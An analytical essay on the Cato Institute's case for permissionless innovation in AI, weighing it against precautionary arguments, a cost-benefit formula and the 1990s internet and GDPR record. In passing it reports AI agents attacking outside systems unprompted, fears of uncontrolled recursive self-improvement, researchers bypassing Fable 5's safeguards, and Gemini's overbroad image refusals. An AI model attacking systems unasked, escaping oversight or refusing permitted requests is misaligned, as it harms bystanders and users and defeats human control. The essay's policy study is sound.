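# The Cato Institute's case for permissionless innovation in artificial intelligence

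## What Cato argues and where the idea came from

The Cato Institute, founded in 1977, is a libertarian think tank in Washington whose stated principles are individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peace. Its position on artificial intelligence, usually called permissionless innovation, follows fairly directly from those principles. Cato argues that people should be free to build and release AI systems without asking a government first, and that when a system does harm, courts and agencies should respond with existing laws.

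Five Cato scholars matter most for the AI work. Jennifer Huddleston was a research fellow when she testified to Congress in 2024 and is now a senior fellow in technology policy, according to her Cato Institute biography. Matt Mittelsteadt, who covers AI, cybersecurity and trade, was a technology policy research fellow in late 2025, according to his Cato Institute biography. David Inserra, the fellow for free expression and technology, spent four years on Meta's content policy teams, according to his Cato Institute biography. Juan Londoño, who has written much of the 2026 commentary, is a policy analyst who came from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, according to the Cato Institute. On 6 February 2026, the Cato Institute (2026) announced the appointment of Kevin Frazier, who helps lead a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, as an adjunct research fellow.

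These scholars write under their own names, and Inserra's main paper on AI carries a notice that readers should not attribute its views to the institute. So "Cato's position" here means a view its scholars share, not one the institute has formally adopted.

### Two rival defaults

Permissionless innovation is a policy default under which developers may build and release new technologies without prior approval, unless someone makes a compelling case that the technology will do serious harm. Under the opposing default, the precautionary principle, a government can restrict a technology that might do serious harm before anyone has proven the harm. Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, described lawmakers' choice on AI as one between these two defaults, and Cato's scholars have since used much the same contrast.

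When the evidence is uncertain, the outcome depends on who has to justify their position. Suppose a company has a new model and experts disagree about whether it will help criminals much. Under permissionless innovation, the company releases the model, and an official who objects has to make the case against it. Under the precautionary principle, the official can hold the model back until the company shows that release is safe enough.

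Neither default is absolute, since permissionless innovation allows restrictions when there is a compelling case for them, and a precautionary regulator can approve new applications. Thierer and colleagues, who favor permissionless innovation, describe precaution as a decision to "preemptively limit or even ban certain applications" out of fear of the worst case. Few defenders of precaution would describe it that way, and most would say they were weighing a risk.

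### From the internet to Mercatus to Cato

The phrase "permissionless innovation" is older than the AI debate. Applied to the internet, it meant that anyone could launch a new service without asking the network's operators. Writers often credit it to Vint Cerf, an engineer who co-designed the internet's core protocols, but that attribution is unconfirmed. Its move into AI policy is easier to trace and came through Adam Thierer.

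Thierer once worked at Cato as director of telecommunications studies, according to a biography from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. He did the writing relevant here later, during twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. Mercatus published his book *Permissionless Innovation*, whose second edition appeared in 2016, and the AI paper in 2017. He has since moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. In *Radical Optionality*, the AI governance scholars Winter and Bullock name Thierer as a representative of the view that government should limit itself to existing law and voluntary standards.

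The 2017 paper starts from an Obama White House request for comments on AI. Thierer and colleagues complained that tales of killer robots destroying humanity had spread from films into many popular nonfiction works. But they noticed that the most restrictive proposals sent to the White House came from respondents worried about discrimination. They particularly objected to a 2016 White House report that called for engineers to build safeguards against discrimination into data systems from the start of the design process. They thought this could give regulators a say over every stage of writing and testing code. They recommended patience instead, with the commercial internet of the 1990s as the model.

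They also predicted that most AI would probably stay "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades, like trading software or Apple's phone assistant, Siri, though they warned that nobody forecasts AI well. The prediction was badly wrong. Less than ten years later, the leading systems are general-purpose, and one of them, Anthropic's Mythos, can find and exploit security holes in software. The default survives this error because in principle it applies whatever the technology can do. But they mostly had narrow tools in mind when they judged the likely harms to be manageable, so anyone who applies the default to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs a new argument that the harms are manageable.

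Thierer's best-known comparison is with the criminal courts. Thierer (2024), in *White House Overreach on AI*, told a House subcommittee that the government should not treat new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". Four months later Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, reversed the phrase, arguing that most AI applications, especially those involving speech, should count as "innocent until proven guilty". His footnote for the whole framework cites a 2023 R Street paper by Thierer. The comparison shows clearly who carries the burden of proof, but it is weaker in another respect, because a criminal court judges something a person has already done, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a product has to predict what it will do.

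Thierer and Inserra set different standards for how much proof of harm is enough, and Inserra's own wording varies. Thierer requires a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. Inserra says at one point that AI should go ahead because nobody has made a convincing case that it is "generally harmful", but in his conclusion he asks for "clear proof of their risk of harm". A technology can be beneficial on the whole and still have one lethal use, so it could pass the "generally harmful" test and fail the others. A safety researcher might also be able to supply clear proof of a *risk* well before any harm occurs.

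Cato adopted the default of permitting innovation, the courtroom comparison and the appeal to the 1990s from others. It also has close personal links to the Mercatus Center, where Mittelsteadt was an AI policy fellow and which lists Huddleston as a former research fellow. Cato's own contribution is mostly in how it applies these ideas, particularly in Inserra's argument about speech and a series of objections in 2026 to arbitrary government power over AI companies.

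### Huddleston's testimony of March 2024

The clearest short statement of the framework is *White House Overreach on AI* (Huddleston, 2024), four pages of testimony given to the same House subcommittee on 21 March 2024. Huddleston made two independent objections to the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

One was that the order marked a shift towards a "precautionary and permissioned" approach. America, she argued, had normally regulated general-purpose technologies lightly, with few technology-specific rules and most decisions left to firms, users and courts. AI was already catching credit card fraud and helping stroke victims speak again, she said, and nobody could predict all its uses. She warned that a rush to respond to worst cases would regulate away good applications along with bad ones. She also cited an estimate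 that AI could raise productivity by 1.5 percent a year and world GDP by $7 trillion over a decade. That estimate deserves caution, because it comes from an article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who present it as an optimistic forecast from Goldman Sachs.

As evidence that the order was precautionary, Huddleston pointed to the sheer number of tasks it gave federal agencies, which in her view laid the groundwork for regulation and nudged officials to "do something". She also pointed to a requirement that developers of high-risk AI notify the government and submit to government-run "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The order's text required somewhat less. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their plans and the results of their own red-team tests, but they did not need an official's approval to release a model. "Precautionary"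 is a fair description of these rules, but "permissioned" is accurate only as a prediction about where the order would lead, which is partly how she used it.

Huddleston also contrasted Biden with his predecessors, quoting a 2019 Trump order about reducing barriers and a 2016 Obama report about developing AI's benefits. The Obama years fit this contrast poorly, because the White House report that Thierer and colleagues had attacked as precautionary also came out in 2016. The tradition she describes is real, but it was less consistent than she made it sound in her testimony.

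Huddleston also objected to a president making such rules without Congress. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry so that the country can meet a national security crisis. He used it to impose reporting duties when there was no such crisis and both chambers of Congress were still debating what to do. Huddleston conceded that Congress might pass a similar regime itself, but she thought that even people who liked the policy should worry about a president imposing it alone, since the next president to hold the power might not share their views. Thierer made much the same complaint about the Act at the same hearing.

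### Objections to Republican policy

Cato's scholars have applied the framework to Republicans as well as to a Democratic president. In 2024, Inserra criticized an outline for legislation from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would have created a licensing regime for AI, made companies liable for various harms, and added audits and mandatory "safety brakes".

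Inserra argued that rules like these damage free expression in two ways. Compliance costs keep new firms out, which leaves users with the speech policies of existing ones. And when governments press developers to suppress misinformation or hate speech, developers suppress lawful opinions too. His example of a bad speech policy was the refusal of Google's Gemini to generate images of white people, even when users asked for historically accurate ones. Yet he didn't want the government to correct Google. He wrote that a company may build its own biases into its product, and that a dissatisfied user is "mere clicks away" from another chatbot, since chatbots lack the network effects that make social media sites hard to leave.

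That seems right about a chatbot's politics, but it does much less for people who never chose the product. The target of an AI-written scam, for example, gains nothing from the scammer's freedom to switch providers. Inserra partly recognises this. He says that the police should pursue the scammer, that firms should stop their models from giving out malware or instructions for bioweapons, and that autonomous weapons justify "extreme caution". For everything else, he recommends enforcing existing law, along with social norms, competition, third-party certification and public education.

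Cato's disagreements with Republicans became more direct under the second Trump administration. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance promised to keep American AI "free from ideological bias". The following month Mittelsteadt advised the White House to drop that goal in *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*. He argued that no developer can remove all bias from a probabilistic system trained on enormous datasets, and that firms required to try would spend their time on testing and compliance. OpenAI had matched Google's Deep Research tool within six weeks, which he thought was possible only because labs could concentrate on engineering. He said Washington should oppose ideological requirements from governments and leave the rest to consumers, who could already choose between companies with quite different outlooks.

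Most of Mittelsteadt's comments concerned tariffs. Data centres can't open without power transformers, and buyers were waiting 120 to 210 weeks for them. American factories supplied only about 20 percent of these transformers. Canada, Mexico and China supplied most of the rest, and all three faced new tariffs. He also noted that the 2018–19 tariffs on Chinese goods had raised semiconductor prices by 3 to 4 percent. This argument comes from Cato's older commitment to free trade. It isn't strictly an argument for permissionless innovation, because a tariff makes AI more expensive to build without requiring anyone's approval. But it shows that these scholars object to government burdens on AI even when they weren't proposed for safety reasons.

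The sharpest conflict came in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Researchers at Amazon had found a narrow way around the model's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The Cato Institute (2026) responded the next day, judging the decision against three requirements of the rule of law: that people can know the rules, that they can adjust their conduct in advance, and that officials act only where they have clear authority. It concluded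 that the decision failed the first two and that its legal basis was seriously doubtful.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, went further on 17 July and called the voluntary scheme a "licensing system in disguise". He preferred even the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process, which he considers deeply flawed, because it at least has published reasons, appeals and oversight by Congress. His inference that companies which skip the tests will face retaliation is less well supported. He reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials on testing and had received assurances that the model was safe, so the episode is better evidence that the government was unpredictable than that it punished a refusal.

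Londoño asked Congress for a law with clear limits on the executive and rules that apply "only to significant risks". In August, after reports that the White House would keep its testing framework secret, the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026) quoted him asking how the public would know that models had no major misalignment (roughly, aims their developers didn't intend) and could be kept under control. Neither statement endorses mandatory approval before release, but asking for a narrow law on frontier AI goes further than relying on existing law, which is notable coming from Cato. A Republican president's use of power led him to this position.

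In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), published on 13 October, Londoño called a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step". A week later, in the summary of *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), he warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech, which makes guardrails on government just as urgent as guardrails on AI. On 13 November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he saw an opening for "sensible, light-touch regulation" because Congress wants heavy rules but the president could veto them. Four days later, in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, Huddleston (2026) argued that policies that block competitive open-source models would hurt the American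 industry abroad.

The framework behind all of this rests on three claims:

- Governments should let people build and release AI unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.
- Light-touch regulation of the internet in the 1990s helped make America the leader in digital technology, and the same approach will work for AI.
- Existing law, such as the law of fraud, discrimination, consumer protection and negligence, can deal with most of the harms AI does, so there is little need for special rules in advance.

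## Whether to wait for evidence of harm

In practice, the first of these claims means waiting for evidence of harm before making rules. Cato's scholars give five arguments for waiting, across several short pieces. The fullest single statement is a Cato commentary published soon after the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025.

### The case against early rules

Nobody knows yet what people will do with AI. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, May 2026), Londoño compares this uncertainty to that of the early internet. Thirty years ago, no lawmaker foresaw large e-commerce markets or a mass of small online businesses, so a regulator who put safety first at all costs would have blocked things that nobody knew were worth protecting. The 2025 commentary calls it "perhaps the height of policymaker hubris" to design a full framework for AI while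 its overall impact is so uncertain.

If nobody can predict how a technology will be used, nobody can predict its harmful uses either. Cato's case for letting people build therefore depends on the unforeseen uses being good on balance. The commentary supports this by claiming that in every historical case the benefits of a new technology dwarfed its downsides. "Every" is too strong (leaded petrol is a possible counterexample), though the pattern holds for most of the famous inventions. It is a much weaker guide to the worst outcomes, because nobody would have survived to record a technology that wiped out humanity.

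According to the commentary, delay also harms people, because slower development would withhold self-driving cars, medical tools and AI-driven cyber defence from those who need them. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had asked AI companies to pause, partly because scientists had used AI to create new viruses. In August, Londoño (2026) replied in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that these viruses attack bacteria, including some that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, so a pause would also hold back treatments for drug-resistant infections.

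Those who want to slow down mostly accept this downside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has become one of the most prominent of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

According to the commentary, some experts expect AI to add 1 to 2 percent to US GDP over the next decade, and more optimistic forecasters expect as much as 8 or 15 percent. These figures estimate the value of AI as a whole, but a rule costs only the part it prevents or postpones, which the commentary never estimates. It calls the cost of strangling the technology "incalculable", which may be true of a ban but isn't obviously true of, say, a two-month test before release.

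Advance rules, which impose duties before any harm occurs (such as getting a licence, running a test or writing a safety plan), may also fit a technology badly once it has changed. *The AI Future* (Frazier, 2026) makes this argument better than the commentary does, observing that companies deploy, test and revise AI tools faster than any committee can follow. But Frazier's remedy is to write rules differently, with pilot programmes that are rigorously evaluated, expiry dates and mandatory reviews. He also wants politicians who can admit that something did not work. A testing requirement that lapsed after two years unless Congress renewed it would meet his objection fairly well. His argument therefore counts against permanent and detailed advance rules, but much less against advance rules in general.

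The commentary also raises regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules they are under for their own benefit. It argues that large companies often support regulation because they can afford to comply and start-ups can't. Its example is a rule based on model size or computing power, which it says inherently favours large players. The example is odd, since a size threshold burdens only those above it, normally the richest labs. It hurts a newcomer only when the newcomer grows big enough to challenge them, though that may be the moment that matters for competition.

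Amodei's essay gives better grounds for the suspicion. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says this coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", though he grants that some of it is legally difficult and needs government support. Rivals who agree to slow down together while keeping their commercial positions look a lot like a cartel, whatever their motives.

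Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, raises a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive proposed the rules. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, but he does not conclude that government should stay out. He thinks that a few unencumbered companies racing for market share are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The risk of capture is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the models are.

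Cato's last argument is that AI development will continue elsewhere whatever the United States or other Western countries enact. The commentary compares AI's progress to water flowing downhill. Cato argues that American rules would therefore put the country at a disadvantage against China, and that people could download capable open-source models anyway. Amodei (2026) accepts much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He would slow the companies in democratic countries, keep export controls in place and seek coordination with China on safety.

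This argument is in tension with the one about delay. If AI advances at the same pace regardless, and Americans can download the results, then American rules reduce American companies' sales without depriving patients of cures. If rules in the leading country would slow the cures, they would presumably slow the dangerous capabilities too. A defender of Cato could reply that American rules would delay everything a little. That seems right, but it makes each argument weaker than it looks on its own.

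### The alarm of September 2026

The dispute intensified sharply in September 2026. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that the company and OpenAI, a former employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), then personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Amodei's first essay came out the following weekend.

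Cato's reply, *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026), appeared on 14 September. Huddleston rejected the predictions of doom and wrote in the summary line that "we've found better solutions to the concerns", ones that balance the risks and let technology progress without shutting down innovation.

Some people who are much less relaxed about AI agree with her title. Four days earlier, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, had told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. But he also wrote that AI was already causing harms and that many of its risks were real. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm so large that nobody could repair or compensate for it, and extinction is only the extreme case. Even a reader who gives extinction no weight still has to consider an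 epidemic or a cyberattack too large for any court to put right.

Londoño had already conceded in his August post that people should take the danger of losing control of frontier AI seriously, especially while testing it. In May he had praised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an early alert system. The center is a federal body that tests models before launch under voluntary agreements with most of the frontier companies. So he wants someone to look for evidence of harm before release, but he objects to making this compulsory.

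### Harms that allow no second try

Waiting for evidence works well when people can see a harm, survive it, and afterwards undo it or compensate the victims. The harms from most defective products meet those conditions. Safety researchers argue that some harms from frontier AI might meet none of them.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies made an early full statement of the case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is deployed, and that copies can spread through theft or open release until no one can recall them. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and a regulator with enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. The detection problem remained three years later. Sloan (2026),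 in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

Amodei's version is more interesting for a defender of waiting because he thinks waiting used to be correct. He writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Because development continued, researchers now have models worth studying.

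Two developments changed Amodei's mind in 2026. First, AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. (The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that it leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system.) Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

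Londoño drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same incident. He thought that testers should build better test environments and that developers should keep going, because a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders. In his view, waiting for evidence of harm had worked because people learned from a small harm, but in Amodei's view the next harm may not be small. The incident can't settle their disagreement, which is about whether capabilities will grow faster than people can fix what goes wrong. Londoño's point about defenders is a good argument against a pause, but a weaker one against staged release, in which security teams must be given a new model before everyone else.

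If Amodei is right about the speed of AI progress, laws may take too long to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* raises this objection to Amodei's earlier preference for passing transparency laws first and binding rules once there was evidence to support them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025. If a light law takes almost three years and powerful AI is one or two years away, binding rules will arrive too late. Transformer wasn't writing about Cato, but the objection applies more strongly to Cato, which would start even later. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He, Pachocki and Anderljung's group were all making a general case rather than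 replying to Cato.

Cato's scholars have not said clearly what evidence would end the wait. When the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos led some officials to reconsider the light-touch approach, Londoño called that "a textbook overcorrection". Frazier (2026) came closer to an answer in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*. (FINRA is the industry body that polices American stockbrokers.) In his summary, he reserves new governance for clear market failures that affect AI adoption and research, and for cases where regulatory uncertainty prevents important development. As worded, both conditions are about getting AI built and used, so harm to bystanders would count only if it qualified as one of those market failures.

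### Precaution for catastrophes only

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, is one of the best-known critics of the strong form of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that it gives no guidance because it forbids any step that risks serious harm. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both. Cato's argument about the victims of delay is a version of his.

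But Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcome is disastrous and nobody can assign it a probability, he thinks precaution can be reasonable, as long as regulators also weigh its downsides. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he defended, for some such cases, the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He was writing about regulation generally, not about Cato, and it is unclear whether AI meets his conditions. If slowing down might leave a hostile state with the most powerful AI, precaution also has a catastrophic worst case, and it is hard to say which option maximin favors.

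Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give Cato some of its best support from outside libertarian circles. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, as electricity's did. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. If change is that slow, people have time to notice harms and respond. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, roughly a society's ability to absorb damage and recover. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence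 would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Some of the evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" weakens Cato's case, though. The paper attributes slow adoption in dangerous fields partly to regulation, such as the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, and says that when new high-stakes uses appear "we can and must regulate them". Its example of what can go wrong is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. So waiting is fairly safe partly because advance rules slow adoption. The paper's argument is also weaker for misuse, because a hospital may take years to adopt a new model, while a criminal can use one that finds software flaws without going through a procurement process.

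### A worked comparison

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show where the two sides part. An advance rule pays for itself when

$$e \times p \times (1 - r) \times H > B$$

Here *p* is the chance of the harm, *H* is its size, and *r* is the share of it that people can repair or compensate for afterwards. *e* is the share of the remaining harm that the rule prevents, and *B* is the benefit society loses because of the rule. In all three cases below, *B* is $10 billion and *p* is 1 percent.

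| Case | *e* | *r* | *H* | Rule saves | Result | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 0.5 | 0.8 | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | fails | 100% |
| Catastrophe | 0.5 | 0 | $10 trillion | $50 billion | passes | 0.2% |
| Catastrophe, weak rule | 0.05 | 0 | $10 trillion | $5 billion | fails | 2% |

The rule against an ordinary harm would break even only if the harm were certain. In the second case the probability is the same, but the rule is worthwhile because the harm is a hundred times larger and irreparable. Someone can therefore support an advance rule while thinking that disaster is very unlikely. The third case has the same danger as the second, but the rule is only a tenth as effective and is no longer worthwhile.

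Most of Cato's arguments are about *e* and *B*. Capture, outdated rules and foreign competitors all make a rule less effective, and delay makes it more burdensome. Londoño's claim about cyber defenders implies a negative *e*, because the rule would help attackers catch up. Huddleston, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute *p*, and the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would also raise *r*. Safety researchers put most weight on a large *H* and an *r* near zero. Amodei adds that *p* depends on how carefully companies build.

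The growth forecasts show that the result depends heavily on *B*. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so postponing a lasting 1 percent gain by a year costs about $300 billion, and postponing a 15 percent gain costs about $4.5 trillion. To break even, the rule in the second case would then need a *p* of 6 percent for the smaller gain or 90 percent for the larger one. But these figures assume that the rule holds back all of AI for a year, as a ban might. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which Thierer co-wrote, attacks a bill that he says envisions comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. Requiring tests for a handful of frontier models would cost far less.

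*H* can change the answer even more. Suppose the harm is human extinction and each of 8 billion lives is valued at only $1 million. *H* is then $8,000 trillion, and a rule with *e* at 0.5 and *B* at $10 billion breaks even if the chance of extinction is one in 400,000. With numbers like these, the formula justifies almost any rule against almost any imaginable disaster. That is a fair reason to distrust it, and it is close to what Cato's scholars fear from policy that starts with worst cases.

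Often nobody knows *p*. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and so is the chance of about 15 percent that, as Frazier notes, Lina Khan gave for a cataclysm when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Frazier is right that such numbers are a poor basis for policy. Without *p*, we can't calculate what the rule saves, but we can still calculate the break-even value and ask whether the evidence puts *p* above or below it. For the ordinary harm, no realistic *p* would justify the rule, so Cato is right to wait. For the catastrophe with an effective rule, waiting is right only if *p* is below one in 500, and the history of earlier technologies can't establish that it is.

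Supporters of permissionless innovation assume that an unknown *p* is too low to justify restrictions until someone shows otherwise, while supporters of the precautionary principle assume it is high enough. Better evidence would help under either assumption, and Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. The voluntary testing that Londoño praised in May would provide some of that evidence, but companies that expect bad results have the least reason to volunteer.

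## The comparison with the early internet

The US government's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s gives supporters of permissionless innovation a precedent for setting few rules while the evidence is thin. Cato's second claim depends on what that policy was and how much it achieved.

### What Washington did in the 1990s

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 mostly dealt with telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. Its best-known contribution to internet law is Section 230, under which a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post. If someone defames a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the author of the post but generally can't sue the forum. The site also keeps its protection if it removes offensive material in good faith. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply, but Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws. Its stated aim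 was to keep the market for internet services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. It held that the private sector should lead, that industry should regulate itself where it could, and that any necessary rules should be minimal, predictable and consistent. It also opposed tariffs and new taxes on internet commerce. The president directed federal agencies to follow these principles, according to the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), but the framework did not bind Congress or the states.

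The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales more heavily than the same sales in shops. Congress extended the ban eight times and then made it permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) describes the ban on access taxes as, in effect, a subsidy. For example, people often pay sales tax on a telephone line, but not when they make the same calls over the internet. The report cites an estimate that states and localities give up as much as $6.5 billion a year in potential revenue.

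All three were new federal measures, and two of them gave internet businesses advantages that their offline rivals lacked. A newspaper can be liable for printing a defamatory letter, but a website is usually not liable for a defamatory comment. "Light-touch" is a fair name for this policy, but Congress used Section 230 to remove some of the existing law that would have applied to the internet. That is in tension with Cato's third claim, that existing law can handle most of AI's harms. AI developers would probably get less protection from Section 230 than websites do, since it covers only information that someone else provides, and a chatbot writes its own answers.

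Congress also passed internet-specific restrictions. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires parents' approval before children under 13 share personal information online, as the Federal Trade Commission's *The Children’s Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA)* explains. Congress passed it four months after the commission asked for such a law. The 1996 Act had made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, and another 1998 law threatened commercial websites with fines and prison for material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court struck down the 1996 ban, and courts never let the 1998 law take effect. The light touch therefore came partly from judges who applied the First Amendment to block stricter rules Congress had passed.

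### Did the policy cause American success?

The Cato Institute's 2025 commentary observes that seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are American technology firms. It calls the light-touch approach of the past 25 years "one reason" for this and names immigrant talent as another.

The list of companies is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft were on it, and Section 230 did little for companies that design chips or sell phones. It plausibly did much more for Google and Meta, whose businesses depend on other people's content. America also had plenty of venture capital, strong universities and a huge domestic market with one main language. The 1997 framework itself acknowledged that government had helped finance the internet's early development. China produced Tencent and Alibaba under heavy state control, although a protected home market helped them. Market value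 is also an imperfect measure of success, since investors will pay for monopoly profits as readily as for better products.

Thierer relies more heavily on the contrast with Europe. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told Congress that Europe's "regulate-first" model had devastated its digital economy. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the best-known European privacy law, took effect only in May 2018, when American companies already dominated much of the European market. The contrast has some basis, because Europe did have a privacy directive in the 1990s that was stricter than American rules. Still, Europe also differs from America in its languages, capital markets and much else, so comparing the two can't show how much of the gap is due to regulation.

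A better test is to follow one market before and after a new rule. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) did this with 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect. Using a regression, they also estimated that the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent (a drop of 0.639 in its natural logarithm).

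The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, so users lost little when they went. Most of the estimated loss comes from apps that nobody launched. The usage of new apps, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45.3 percent, almost as much as their number. It would have fallen much less if developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, because higher costs would then have deterred mainly the flops. The rule seems to have kept out successes and failures nearly alike. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that GDPR would eventually cut consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32 percent. This illustrates Cato's argument that regulators block things nobody yet knows are worth protecting.

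(Second-hand versions of these figures need care. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, cites a 2022 study as finding that 33 percent fewer new apps entered the European market. If this is the study Marar means, the figure confuses the apps that left with the new ones that never arrived.)

The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. In the year after GDPR, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7 to 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues infer that GDPR affected the whole world, since it covers any firm that handles EU residents' data. In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) offer the simpler explanation that Google was purging its store. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android. Its store then lost 116,654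 apps in one day in March 2018, well before GDPR took effect, while Apple's store saw no similar collapse.

This reply seriously weakens the finding about apps that left, but has less effect on the finding about new ones. The number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain, and the consumer-surplus estimate depends on new apps. However, new releases might have slowed on both platforms anyway as the app market matured. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that GDPR deterred useful products, but the 32 percent figure could easily be too high.

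The estimate also leaves out the value of privacy, which GDPR was supposed to protect. That benefit may have been modest. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), which Kollnig co-wrote, found little change in the number of tracking services in apps and limited compliance with the law. A costly rule that achieved little is roughly what Cato would predict. But GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as Google, so the study is more relevant to broad AI laws than to rules for a few frontier developers.

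### What the light touch left behind

Critics of the 1990s policy argue that it caused harms that outlasted the boom. The critics discussed here respond to the general argument without naming Cato.

Privacy is the best-documented case. The 1997 framework preferred self-regulation but promised to "reevaluate" if industry could not protect people's data. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported that 97 percent of a random sample of commercial websites collected personal information. Only 20 percent of those sites at least partly followed all four standard principles: telling users what data they collected, giving them choices about its use, letting them see it and keeping it secure. The figures had been improving, but a majority of the commissioners concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress for a law. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, as Gabriel Weinberg,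 the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, complains in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*.
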